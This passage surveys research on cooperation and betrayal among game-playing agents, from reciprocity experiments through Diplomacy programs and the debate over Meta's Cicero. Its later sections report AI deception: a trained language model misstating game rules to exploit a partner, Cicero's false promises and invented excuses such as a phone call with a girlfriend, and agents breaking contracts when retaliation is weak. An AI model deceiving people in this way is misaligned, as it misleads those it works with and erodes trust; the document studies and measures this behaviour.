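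In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with one another and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. More noise in training made this reciprocity appear sooner. When group members shared rewards equally and saw the reward-sharing matrix without noise, reciprocity never appeared.

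Some agents also responded to how others had treated third parties. In a three-player version, two agents played at a time while the third watched. One agent only watched until the final round, when it first played. It defected much more often if it had seen its partner always defect than if it had seen that partner always cooperate. It did this less reliably when it had to remember one player's good record and another's bad one, although the results improved when training included more games against older versions of the agents.

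Baker also tested whether agents could choose and keep partners. In Prisoner's Buddy, five players each choose another player or sit out. Two players who choose each other get 2 each. A player whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the player they chose gains 1. Suppose Ann and Ben are partners, but Ann and Cleo choose each other while Ben still chooses Ann. Ann gets 3 that round instead of 2, and Ben loses 2. Selfishly trained agents formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with RUSP formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole episode.

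A harder game, Oasis, puts three agents in a simulated physical world with enough food for two. They can attack one another, and an agent that dies returns at the edge of the area after 100 time steps. With selfish training, deaths were spread almost evenly among the agents. With RUSP, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent, so the other two had largely excluded it. The rule about where agents return cannot explain this imbalance by itself, because it applied to the selfish agents too.

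Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary. A pair trained as a fixed team controlled the food more consistently and earned more than the RUSP agents, so the RUSP agents had not learned to cooperate fully, even after millions of episodes. In Oasis and Prisoner's Buddy, a good partnership raises the total reward, so neither game is zero-sum. In Gifting, a partnership only takes reward from the third player.

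### Language models trained on their own payoffs

The agents in these learning experiments started with no knowledge of social life, whereas language models learn from human writing, and further training usually makes them more cooperative in conversation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this background keeps them cooperative when reinforcement learning rewards each model only for its own payoff. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy.

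One of these games, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. In every round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player sees one of two rock-paper-scissors hands, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. Giving all ten coins to the player who values them more produces a total of 100 points, while an even split produces 55. Because the roles change between rounds, both players gain if they always do this.

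The trained models learned to tell each other the truth about their hands but not to cooperate, and both then demanded all the coins. In one run, a model trained against GPT-5 nano also learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand wins.

Models rewarded for the joint total cooperated perfectly with copies of themselves but gave everything to greedy partners. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, agents that gave weight to their partner's payoff had the same weakness and kept cooperating with a defector.

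### Shaping how the other player learns

Opponent shaping takes a different approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as part of the scenery, whereas a shaping agent takes into account that its actions change what the other player will learn to do. Piche and colleagues used a form called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a move is how much better the player can expect to do after it than on average from that position. If *A*ₜ is Ann's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ is Ben's, ordinary training reinforces her move in proportion to *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

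*A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ(*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + … + *γ*ᵗ*A*₀)

where *β* sets the strength of the effect and *γ*, which is below 1, makes older rounds count for less. If the earlier rounds went well for Ann, the sum in brackets is positive and training also reinforces moves that help Ben. If they went badly, it is negative and training discourages such moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this produced tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs reached high joint payoffs. The trained models cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always defected against greedy ones. Piche and colleagues then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new models against those from the six successful runs. The new models learned to cooperate because exploiting these partners was not profitable.

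Shaping can lead to exploitation as well as cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) let one copy of a small language model, the shaper, learn from how its opponent changed over five episodes, while the opponent, an ordinary learner, updated after each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each got 1.00 per round, whereas a shaper got 3.96 and held its opponent to 0.10. In stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but a lone cooperator fares badly, adding a shaper raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. The shaper pursued its own reward in both games, which led it to exploit its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in stag hunt.

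Two agents that can exploit each other in this way may end up cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out from the play which kind it faced. The agents learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect if they trained only against another learner or were told whom they faced.

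Weis and colleagues used separate experiments to trace how this result arises. An agent trained against many strategies learned to adapt to its opponent during a game. A new agent trained against this adaptable one learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. As in Baker's experiments, the agents learned to reciprocate only when they had to judge their partner from its behaviour.

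All three shaping studies used two-player games, and Piche and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. Ann's threat to stop cooperating is powerful when she is Ben's only possible partner, but in Gifting he could respond by exchanging chips with Cleo, leaving Ann with nothing.

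## Equilibrium search in Diplomacy without talk

In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe in the years before the First World War. Only one can win outright, but players rarely win without help, so every ally is also a rival. In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, so they can only propose or end an alliance through their moves.

### Orders, supports and the size of a turn

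The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of armies and fleets. A player who captures more centres can build more units, and whoever holds 18 centres wins. On each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit's hold or move, even if that unit belongs to another player.

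All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so support decides most fights. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich into the same province. The armies bounce, and neither gets in. If a second French army, in Marseilles, supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont on the same turn, the attack cancels that support and the two armies bounce again. Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out, but it can't ask for it because the players can't communicate.

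A support order only works if it exactly matches the move of the unit it supports. If Italy supports a German attack on Burgundy and Germany attacks somewhere else, Italy has wasted the order.

Diplomacy has too many possible moves for ordinary tree search. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 26¹⁰, or 140 trillion, possible combinations of orders. Anthony and colleagues estimate that the seven players together have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations on a single turn. They estimate the size of the whole game tree at 10⁹⁰⁰, compared with 10¹²³ for chess.

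Secrecy causes a second problem, because Diplomacy players choose their orders without knowing what the others have chosen that turn, whereas in max^n the player to move at each node knows what the others have already done. Rivals can counter a player whose orders are predictable, so a good plan usually has to be a mixed strategy.

### SearchBot

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, got around both problems with a program called SearchBot, which searches only the current turn and considers only orders that people would plausibly give. On every turn it does the following:

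1. A neural network that imitates human play, called the blueprint, estimates how likely each player is to choose each combination of orders. It learned from 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings.
2. For each player, SearchBot keeps the most likely combinations, usually five for every unit the player has. A player with three units therefore has 15 candidates.
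3. Regret matching looks for an equilibrium of the small game in which every player picks one candidate.
4. To find out what an outcome of that small game is worth, SearchBot plays on for two or three more rounds of movement with everyone following the blueprint. The network then estimates the payoff vector.

Regret matching is a learning procedure that the program repeats many times before it commits to a move. A player's regret for an option is the running total of how much better that option would have done than the player's strategy at the time. On each repetition, the player ignores options with negative regret and chooses among the rest in proportion to their regrets. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no regret is positive, all the options are equally likely.

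Suppose the three options have values of 2, 4 and 3 against the orders the other players choose this time. The current strategy averages 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 = 2.5. The first option does 0.5 worse than this average, the second 1.5 better and the third 0.5 better, so the regrets become 2.5, 2.5 and −1.5. On the next repetition, the player chooses each of the first two options with probability 1/2.

If each of the seven players has 15 candidate moves, there are 15⁷ possible combinations, about 171 million. SearchBot avoids evaluating them all by drawing one move for each player, then checking each player's alternatives against the moves drawn for the other six. This takes about 7 × 15 = 105 evaluations. SearchBot repeats the process 256 to 4,096 times a turn, which takes 2 to 20 minutes.

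In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies under regret matching approach a Nash equilibrium. With seven players, the only guarantee is that their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would gain on average by committing to one fixed option. Such an equilibrium may require players to coordinate choices that they actually make separately. Gray and colleagues tested how much this mattered in simulated games and found that strategies from separate runs of the search fitted together about as well as strategies from a single run, probably because every run started from the same human-like candidates and forecasts.

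A printout of one search for the opening turn shows how the program departs from the blueprint, its model of people. The blueprint gave a probability of 62% to a Turkish opening that sends the fleet to the Black Sea, one army to Bulgaria and the other to Constantinople, but the search cut this to 3%. An opening that differs only in sending the last army to Armenia, on the Russian border, rose from 25% to 83%. The estimated scores for the two openings were 12.8% and 13.8% respectively, so the search largely dropped the usual human choice for a gain of one percentage point, which may be no bigger than the error in the estimates.

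### How well SearchBot played

In these experiments, a win scores 100% and the players share the 100% in a draw, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each. SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webdiplomacy.net and averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the score combines results from several versions of the program.

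Most of SearchBot's strength came from searching that single turn. Against six copies of DipNet, a 2019 program that imitates people, a single copy of the blueprint scored 20.2% and a single SearchBot scored 51.1%. A single DipNet scored 0.7% against six SearchBots.

A simpler program, BRBot, assumed that the other six players would follow the blueprint and chose its best reply. Against six players that did follow the blueprint, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. Against six SearchBots, BRBot scored 11.1%. As in the Spades experiments, an exact model of the opponents helped a lot when it was correct but could hurt when it was wrong.

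Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in the programs. Each game had one expert and six copies of the same program, and the experts played 35 games against each program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. All of their score against SearchBot came from the five games they played as France. SearchBot's strength may not fully explain this result, because six copies of a program share the same habits and may cooperate more easily with one another than with a stranger.

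SearchBot was weakest in endgames. When one player was about to win unless the rest united, it sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Gray and colleagues found that in some of these positions, none of its candidate orders could have prevented the loss. They suspect the network also contributed to the problem, because it sees only the current board and the most recent orders and so may predict poorly how players respond to being attacked. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed some of the games, complained that in one of them SearchBot, playing Italy, kept switching between attacking Austria and leaving it alone.

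### Learning without human games

Anthony and colleagues had already used a related search for training. Their method, best-response policy iteration, starts with a network that imitates human players. It samples some candidate orders for one player, tests each against the same sets of sampled orders for the other six, and picks the candidate with the best average result. The network then learns to predict these picks, and the cycle repeats. In the strongest version, the opponents' orders come from a randomly chosen earlier network, so that the agent does not train only against its latest version. One such agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, somewhat above the seven-player average of 14.3%, while one DipNet scored only 0.8% against six of the trained agents.

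In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) then trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. DORA starts with random networks and plays against itself. On each turn it uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium, and it trains its networks to predict the orders and scores that result.

DORA has no human play to imitate, so it has to discover useful combinations of orders itself. In one position, France would be doing well except that exactly two combinations of Austrian orders can dislodge one of its units. Random picks would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead takes combinations that already look good, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the new combination to its candidates if it does better against what the other players are currently doing.

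This worked very well with two players. In a popular version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck, and it won all 13 of its games as Austria. It was still some way from an equilibrium, since a program trained only to beat it won about 90% of the time.

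In the full game, an agent's score depended on who the other six players were. Each row below gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. The "human-started" agent trained in nearly the same way as DORA but began with networks trained on human games and kept using the human-like network to propose orders throughout training.

| Agent playing alone | Six opponents | Score |
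|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started | 0.5% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started | 2.2% |

Skill alone cannot explain these scores. If the more skilled agent always scored higher, at least one agent in any pair should reach 14.3% when it plays alone against copies of the other. DORA and SearchBot both fell short of that against each other, as did the two runs of DORA, which differed only in their random starting point.

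### Conventions and the choice among equilibria

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the results to the need to match supports with attacks. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a unit next to a province that Cleo defends with one unit, and both would benefit from driving Cleo out. One has to attack while the other supports that attack. If both attack, they bounce, and if each supports an attack by the other, nobody attacks.

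Ann attacking with Ben's support is one equilibrium, and Ben attacking with Ann's support is another. Copies of an agent that trained together will settle on one of them, perhaps by an arbitrary rule such as always letting the northern player attack. A player who learned the opposite rule will fail to coordinate with them every time, even though that rule works just as well among players who share it. The same problem arises in the Lemonade Stand Game, where each player can play a correct part in a different equilibrium. In Diplomacy it can recur on every turn, for every pair of neighbours.

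A convention is an arbitrary rule that works because everyone follows it. The table is good evidence that separately trained agents end up with incompatible conventions, though it does not show which ones clash. The agents may disagree about who supports whom, which neighbour to attack first, or how to treat a player who has just attacked them. The human-started agent's 36.3% against SearchBot shows that the starting point matters. Both agents had learned from human games, so the human-started agent could take advantage of habits they shared.

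Six-player poker is a counterexample, because Pluribus learned entirely by self-play and beat professionals. Its methods were similar to those of the Diplomacy programs. A form of regret minimisation produced a strategy for the whole game in eight days on one 64-core server, and Pluribus improved on it during play by searching from the current situation. Its search assumed less about later play than SearchBot's did, since it allowed each player to continue in any of four styles, including one biased towards folding and another towards raising. Over 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate at that level.

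Two professionals also each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. The copies could not collude against the human because Pluribus is not told who its opponents are.

Anthony and colleagues point out that poker players often fold early, leaving only two in the hand, and that the rules forbid collusion. A poker bet also takes effect whatever the other players do, whereas an order to support another player's unit works only if that player gives the matching order. Pluribus could therefore win without learning anyone's conventions, so we can learn little from its success about whether an agent can find and keep allies.

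### Penalising departures from human play

More self-play would not give DORA human conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) compares the problem to language: agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English, however much computing power they had. An agent has to learn human conventions from human data. An agent that only imitates people learns them but plays weakly. Search makes play stronger but moves it away from those conventions, as the Turkish opening shows.

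Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two in an algorithm called piKL. Let π(*a*) be the probability with which a player chooses option *a*, and τ(*a*) the probability that a person would, according to the imitation network. Every player in the search tries to maximise

average payoff − λ × (sum over all options of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)))

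The sum in brackets is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the player chooses exactly as people do and grows as the player favours options that people rarely choose. The weight λ sets how much this costs. If *Q*(*a*) is the average payoff of option *a* against the others' current play, the best choice is to make π(*a*) proportional to

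τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Suppose people choose the first of two options with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, but the first is worth 0.3 and the second 0.5.

| λ | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With λ at 1, the player hardly departs from human habit. With λ at 0.01, it takes the better option almost every time. With λ at 0.1, its mixture has an average payoff of 0.43 and a penalty of about 0.05, for a total of 0.38. At the same λ, copying people exactly would total 0.34 with no penalty, and always taking the better option would also total 0.34, from a payoff of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.16.

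If the estimated scores of the two Turkish openings are held fixed, a λ of 0.1 would barely change the odds between them, and the usual human opening would remain more than twice as likely as the move to Armenia. With a λ of 0.001, the same one-point gain would multiply the odds in favour of Armenia by about 29,000.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well each version predicted the orders people gave in 226 games and how it scored against six copies of the imitation network. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted people about 6% better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

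The benefit was small when the opponents were programs, and it could be due to chance. In games among agents drawn at random from a pool of eight, piKL with λ at 0.001 averaged 32.9% and a search with no penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

### Many kinds of opponent

piKL uses a single λ for every player. But some people calculate carefully while others play by habit, and a program built to win should not rely on habit as much as it expects others to. DiL-piKL, the version in the 2022 paper, replaces the single λ with a range. Each time the search updates its strategies, it draws a λ for each player from a list running from 0.0001 to 0.1. The forecast for Ben therefore mixes low values, at which he nearly always takes the best option, with higher ones, at which he mostly plays as people do.

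The agent then plays with λ at 0.0001, close to pure payoff maximisation. During the search, however, the other players expect it to be an ordinary member of the population, because they cannot know its real λ. Prob-max^n similarly separates how a player actually plays from how the others expect it to play.

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced regret matching with DiL-piKL in DORA's training and used the imitation network as a fixed reference. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. During training, each player's λ was either 0.0001 or 0.1 in Diplodocus-Low, and either 0.01 or 0.1 in Diplodocus-High.

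In games against a fixed population of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 20% for the human-started agent, 13% for DORA and 7% for SearchBot. But five of the eight programs in that population also used DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus was playing mostly against similar programs.

### The human tournament

The more convincing test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which country it had, and they received an hourly wage rather than prizes, to discourage collusion. The programs included the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and a new BRBot, which had trained to play the best reply to six programs that imitated people.

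| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% | 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranks cover everyone who played at least five games and adjust for opponents' strength and the countries each player drew. Bakhtin and colleagues say the errors are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Its lead of 13 or 14 points over DORA is much more certain. DORA, which was superhuman at the two-player game, was roughly average here. All three programs with a model of human play did well, so having such a model seems to have mattered more than how it was used.

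Three expert players also judged the programs without knowing which was which, each reviewing seven games by each program. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and a version as the program they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed sharply about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak, perhaps partly because no two experts saw the same games.

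The experts' remarks about alliances are more informative than the scores. One expert thought DORA did not allow for vindictiveness, because as Turkey it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. The same expert saw BRBot offer support to all its neighbours at once, which was as uninformative as offering it to nobody, and then attack them when it could. Diplodocus-High signalled well but, according to another expert, kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had turned it down. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and sometimes dropped one before benefiting from it.

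*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against Diplodocus and later worked on Cicero, a program for Diplomacy with talk. He recalls that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets, which left its border with France almost undefended. The strategy worked because most French players did not see a Germany full of fleets as a threat and left it alone. As England, Diplodocus once abandoned its whole homeland for ground that was easier to defend, and later retook it.

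Zijlstra now fights harder for safe areas and less for his home centres, but he still will not copy the German opening. He thinks it might raise his average score, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as a general difference: reinforcement learning favours the best average result, while people give more weight to the worst possible one. One player's memories, chosen for a collection of surprises, cannot show how often Diplodocus took such risks.

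In another game, Zijlstra was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players would usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which he took as a sign of goodwill, and repeatedly supported his units when this had no tactical use. He began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus attacked at once. It may not have planned the attack, though this looks like deliberate deception. Diplodocus searches one turn at a time, and its search doesn't commit it to its earlier signals, so supporting Austria may have looked best on one turn and attacking it on the next.

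## Promises, honesty and deception in Diplomacy with talk

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk privately in pairs before each turn. They can agree on which unit will support which attack, so coordination depends much less on shared conventions. But agreements are not binding, and a player discovers a betrayal only after the orders have taken effect.

### Negotiating in a formal protocol

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied this problem without natural language. They let no-press agents trained by Anthony and colleagues sign contracts that each limit the orders two players may give on the next turn.

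In Mutual Proposal, the simpler of the two protocols, the only possible contract is a one-turn peace. Neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold one of the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without the peace, and proposes the peace if it estimates that this would raise its own chance of winning. The peace takes effect if both players propose it.

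Under Propose-Choose, a contract fixes all the orders that its two players will give. Each agent offers one contract to each of the others, then picks one of the contracts it has offered or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so a one-sided offer will probably fail.

The agents compare contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the contract with the highest product of the two players' gains over what each could expect without a contract. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 15% chance of winning without a contract. A contract that raises these chances to 20% and 16% has a product of 5 × 1 = 5, while one that raises both to 18% has a product of 3 × 3 = 9, so they choose the second.

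If Ben could instead reach 17% by dealing with Cleo, the equal contract would gain him only 1 point, and the product of the two gains would fall to 3. A contract that gives Ann 17% and Ben 19% would then do better, with a product of 2 × 2 = 4. The agents estimate such alternatives by simulating the deals that every pair of players might make, so a player with other possible partners gets better terms.

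When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as non-negotiating agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. Both kinds of agent used the same networks to choose and evaluate orders, so the whole difference came from the agreements.

### Breaking contracts and punishing those who do

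Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding. Their Conditional Deviator agent signs a contract, assumes that its partner will keep it, and looks for its own best orders, whether or not the contract allows them. Knowing exactly what a partner will do is as useful for attacking that partner as for cooperating with it, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

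Two kinds of agent defended themselves against deviators. Binary Negotiators stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning Agents went further and, for the rest of the game, chose orders to maximise their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. In a social-range matrix, their weight on the deviator's outcome would fall from 0 to −1. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

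The Learned Deviator keeps every contract until a turn when its gain from breaking one would be above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate would be below another. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games at each setting. At the best settings, it won 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game has a winner, the larger advantage means winning about 14.5% of games rather than 14.3%.

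The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. When it broke one, it did so late in the game, on average around turn 82 of about 101 under Mutual Proposal. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but those wins can't all be attributed to betrayal, because it waited until its rivals were weak.

Punishment therefore made an entirely self-interested agent almost perfectly reliable. But punishing another player weakens the punisher's own position, as attacking a leader does in Hearts, and the other players benefit without giving anything up. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves.

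### How Cicero connects talk to plans

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game in English. Bakhtin and colleagues built it from a planner and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. It works in five steps:

1. A network that imitates people reads the board and Cicero's conversation with each player, and estimates what orders that player will give. piKL planning then shifts the estimate towards orders that would benefit the player.
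2. Cicero chooses its own best orders against these predictions.
3. For each message, it forms an intent, which consists of its own planned orders and a set of orders for the recipient. From the orders it thinks the recipient might plausibly give, it picks those that are best for Cicero.
4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters reject messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.

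Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. In one example, Cicero plays France and asks England to stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that an English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England refuses, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two provinces undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

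To teach the language model to follow an intent, Bakhtin and colleagues had to label each human message with the plan it described. The sender's actual orders were unreliable labels because people lie and change their minds. The researchers trained a separate network on turns that a lie detector had classified as truthful, and used it to infer the plan from the message. The language model also learned from dishonest messages, but each was paired with the plan it described rather than the sender's real plan. A model trained this way should describe whatever plan it receives, so giving it Cicero's real plan should produce an honest message.

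Experts judged 93% of sample messages consistent with Cicero's plan before any filtering, compared with 76% of messages from a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board. The filter for contradictions caught 65% of the faulty messages in a test set.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Nobody in the league had been told which games included a program, and no in-game message suggested that a player had noticed. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues think helped to hide Cicero's mistakes. The league score combines tactics with talk, so it can't show how much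 either contributed.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call it an expert liar in *AI Deception*. They quote Mike Lewis, a member of Meta's team, making the stronger claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", and give several counterexamples from the game records.

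In the main example given by Park and colleagues, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Once England trusted this promise, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have just changed its plan, because it agreed to the invasion before making the promise. Cicero also agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to attack. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

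Park and colleagues hold Cicero to a stricter standard of honesty than Meta does. Meta tried to make each message match Cicero's plan at the time. Park and colleagues also require Cicero to keep its promises later, and they define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive people even if none of its parts represents a lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly classifies Cicero as deceptive because of its effects, while accepting that its designers aimed for honesty and did not anticipate the deception.

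Cicero's design suggests how it could make false promises. The planner supplied intents only for the current turn. For later turns, the intents came from a network that imitates people, so a promise about next spring described what a person might do, not what Cicero had decided to do. This applies to the promise to defend England if someone invaded. The promise was false and helped Cicero, but Cicero could have made it without planning to deceive, so Park and colleagues' word "premeditated" may be too strong. The story about the girlfriend had nothing to do with orders, so matching messages to plans could not have prevented it.

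Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, partly defends it in his recollections for Dharna and colleagues. He says it generally did not lie about what it was going to do, and this was good strategy because each lie makes later messages less believable. When Cicero planned to attack someone, an honest message would have given the plan away, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero sent nothing.

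On the next turn, however, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time and claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra assumes that it had learned this excuse from people who had also gone silent. Players often believed the excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero had used it on them before. The filter was meant to protect the secrets of a program designed to be honest, but it led Cicero to lie about why it had not replied.

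### Modelling a partner without valuing the partner's outcome

Cicero needs a good model of what its partners want, because it has to predict which proposals they will accept. But when it chooses its own orders, their payoffs count for nothing. It picks the orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is Cicero's own expected score and τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. The second term is the only one that directly favours keeping a promise, and it does so only because people usually keep theirs.

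Suppose that after a promise to England, the imitation network gives the promised orders a probability of 80% and an attack on England a probability of 4%. The promised orders are 20 times as likely, which gives them an advantage of 0.003 × ln 20, or about 0.009, over the attack. If scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero will attack whenever doing so raises its estimated score by more than about 0.9 percentage points. The harm to England affects this decision only if it changes Cicero's own prospects.

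Cicero is helpful in that it looks for plans that benefit both sides, since a partner is more likely to go along with them. An agent that gave its partner's outcome a positive weight would sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would leave the agent better off. The Learned Deviator, like Cicero, gave its partners' outcomes no weight, yet it kept more than 99% of its contracts, so a high rate of kept promises could reflect either goodwill or fear of punishment. Turns when an agent would gain from betrayal and nobody could retaliate are more informative, but they are rare.

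Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero also ignores part of its own long-term interest, because it does not model how a message will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Before breaking a contract, Kramár's Learned Deviator at least estimated how strongly the other players could retaliate.

### How often Cicero broke its word and changed people's minds

The examples from the game records show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured the frequency in 24 new games. Each game had two to four people, who knew they were playing with a program, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats.

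People entered their planned orders before talking, and marked any message they sent or received that they considered a lie. A parser then turned messages into moves. A player broke a commitment if a promised move was missing from their final orders. A player persuaded someone if the other player adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

| Sender | Recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
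|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person | Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as people did to each other, but it was also about half as persuasive. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only 51% of the cases the parser flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. The parser also looked only for specific moves, so it could not detect a false offer of alliance. Cicero's low rate is therefore consistent with the broken promises that Park and colleagues found, some of which concerned general relationships or later turns.

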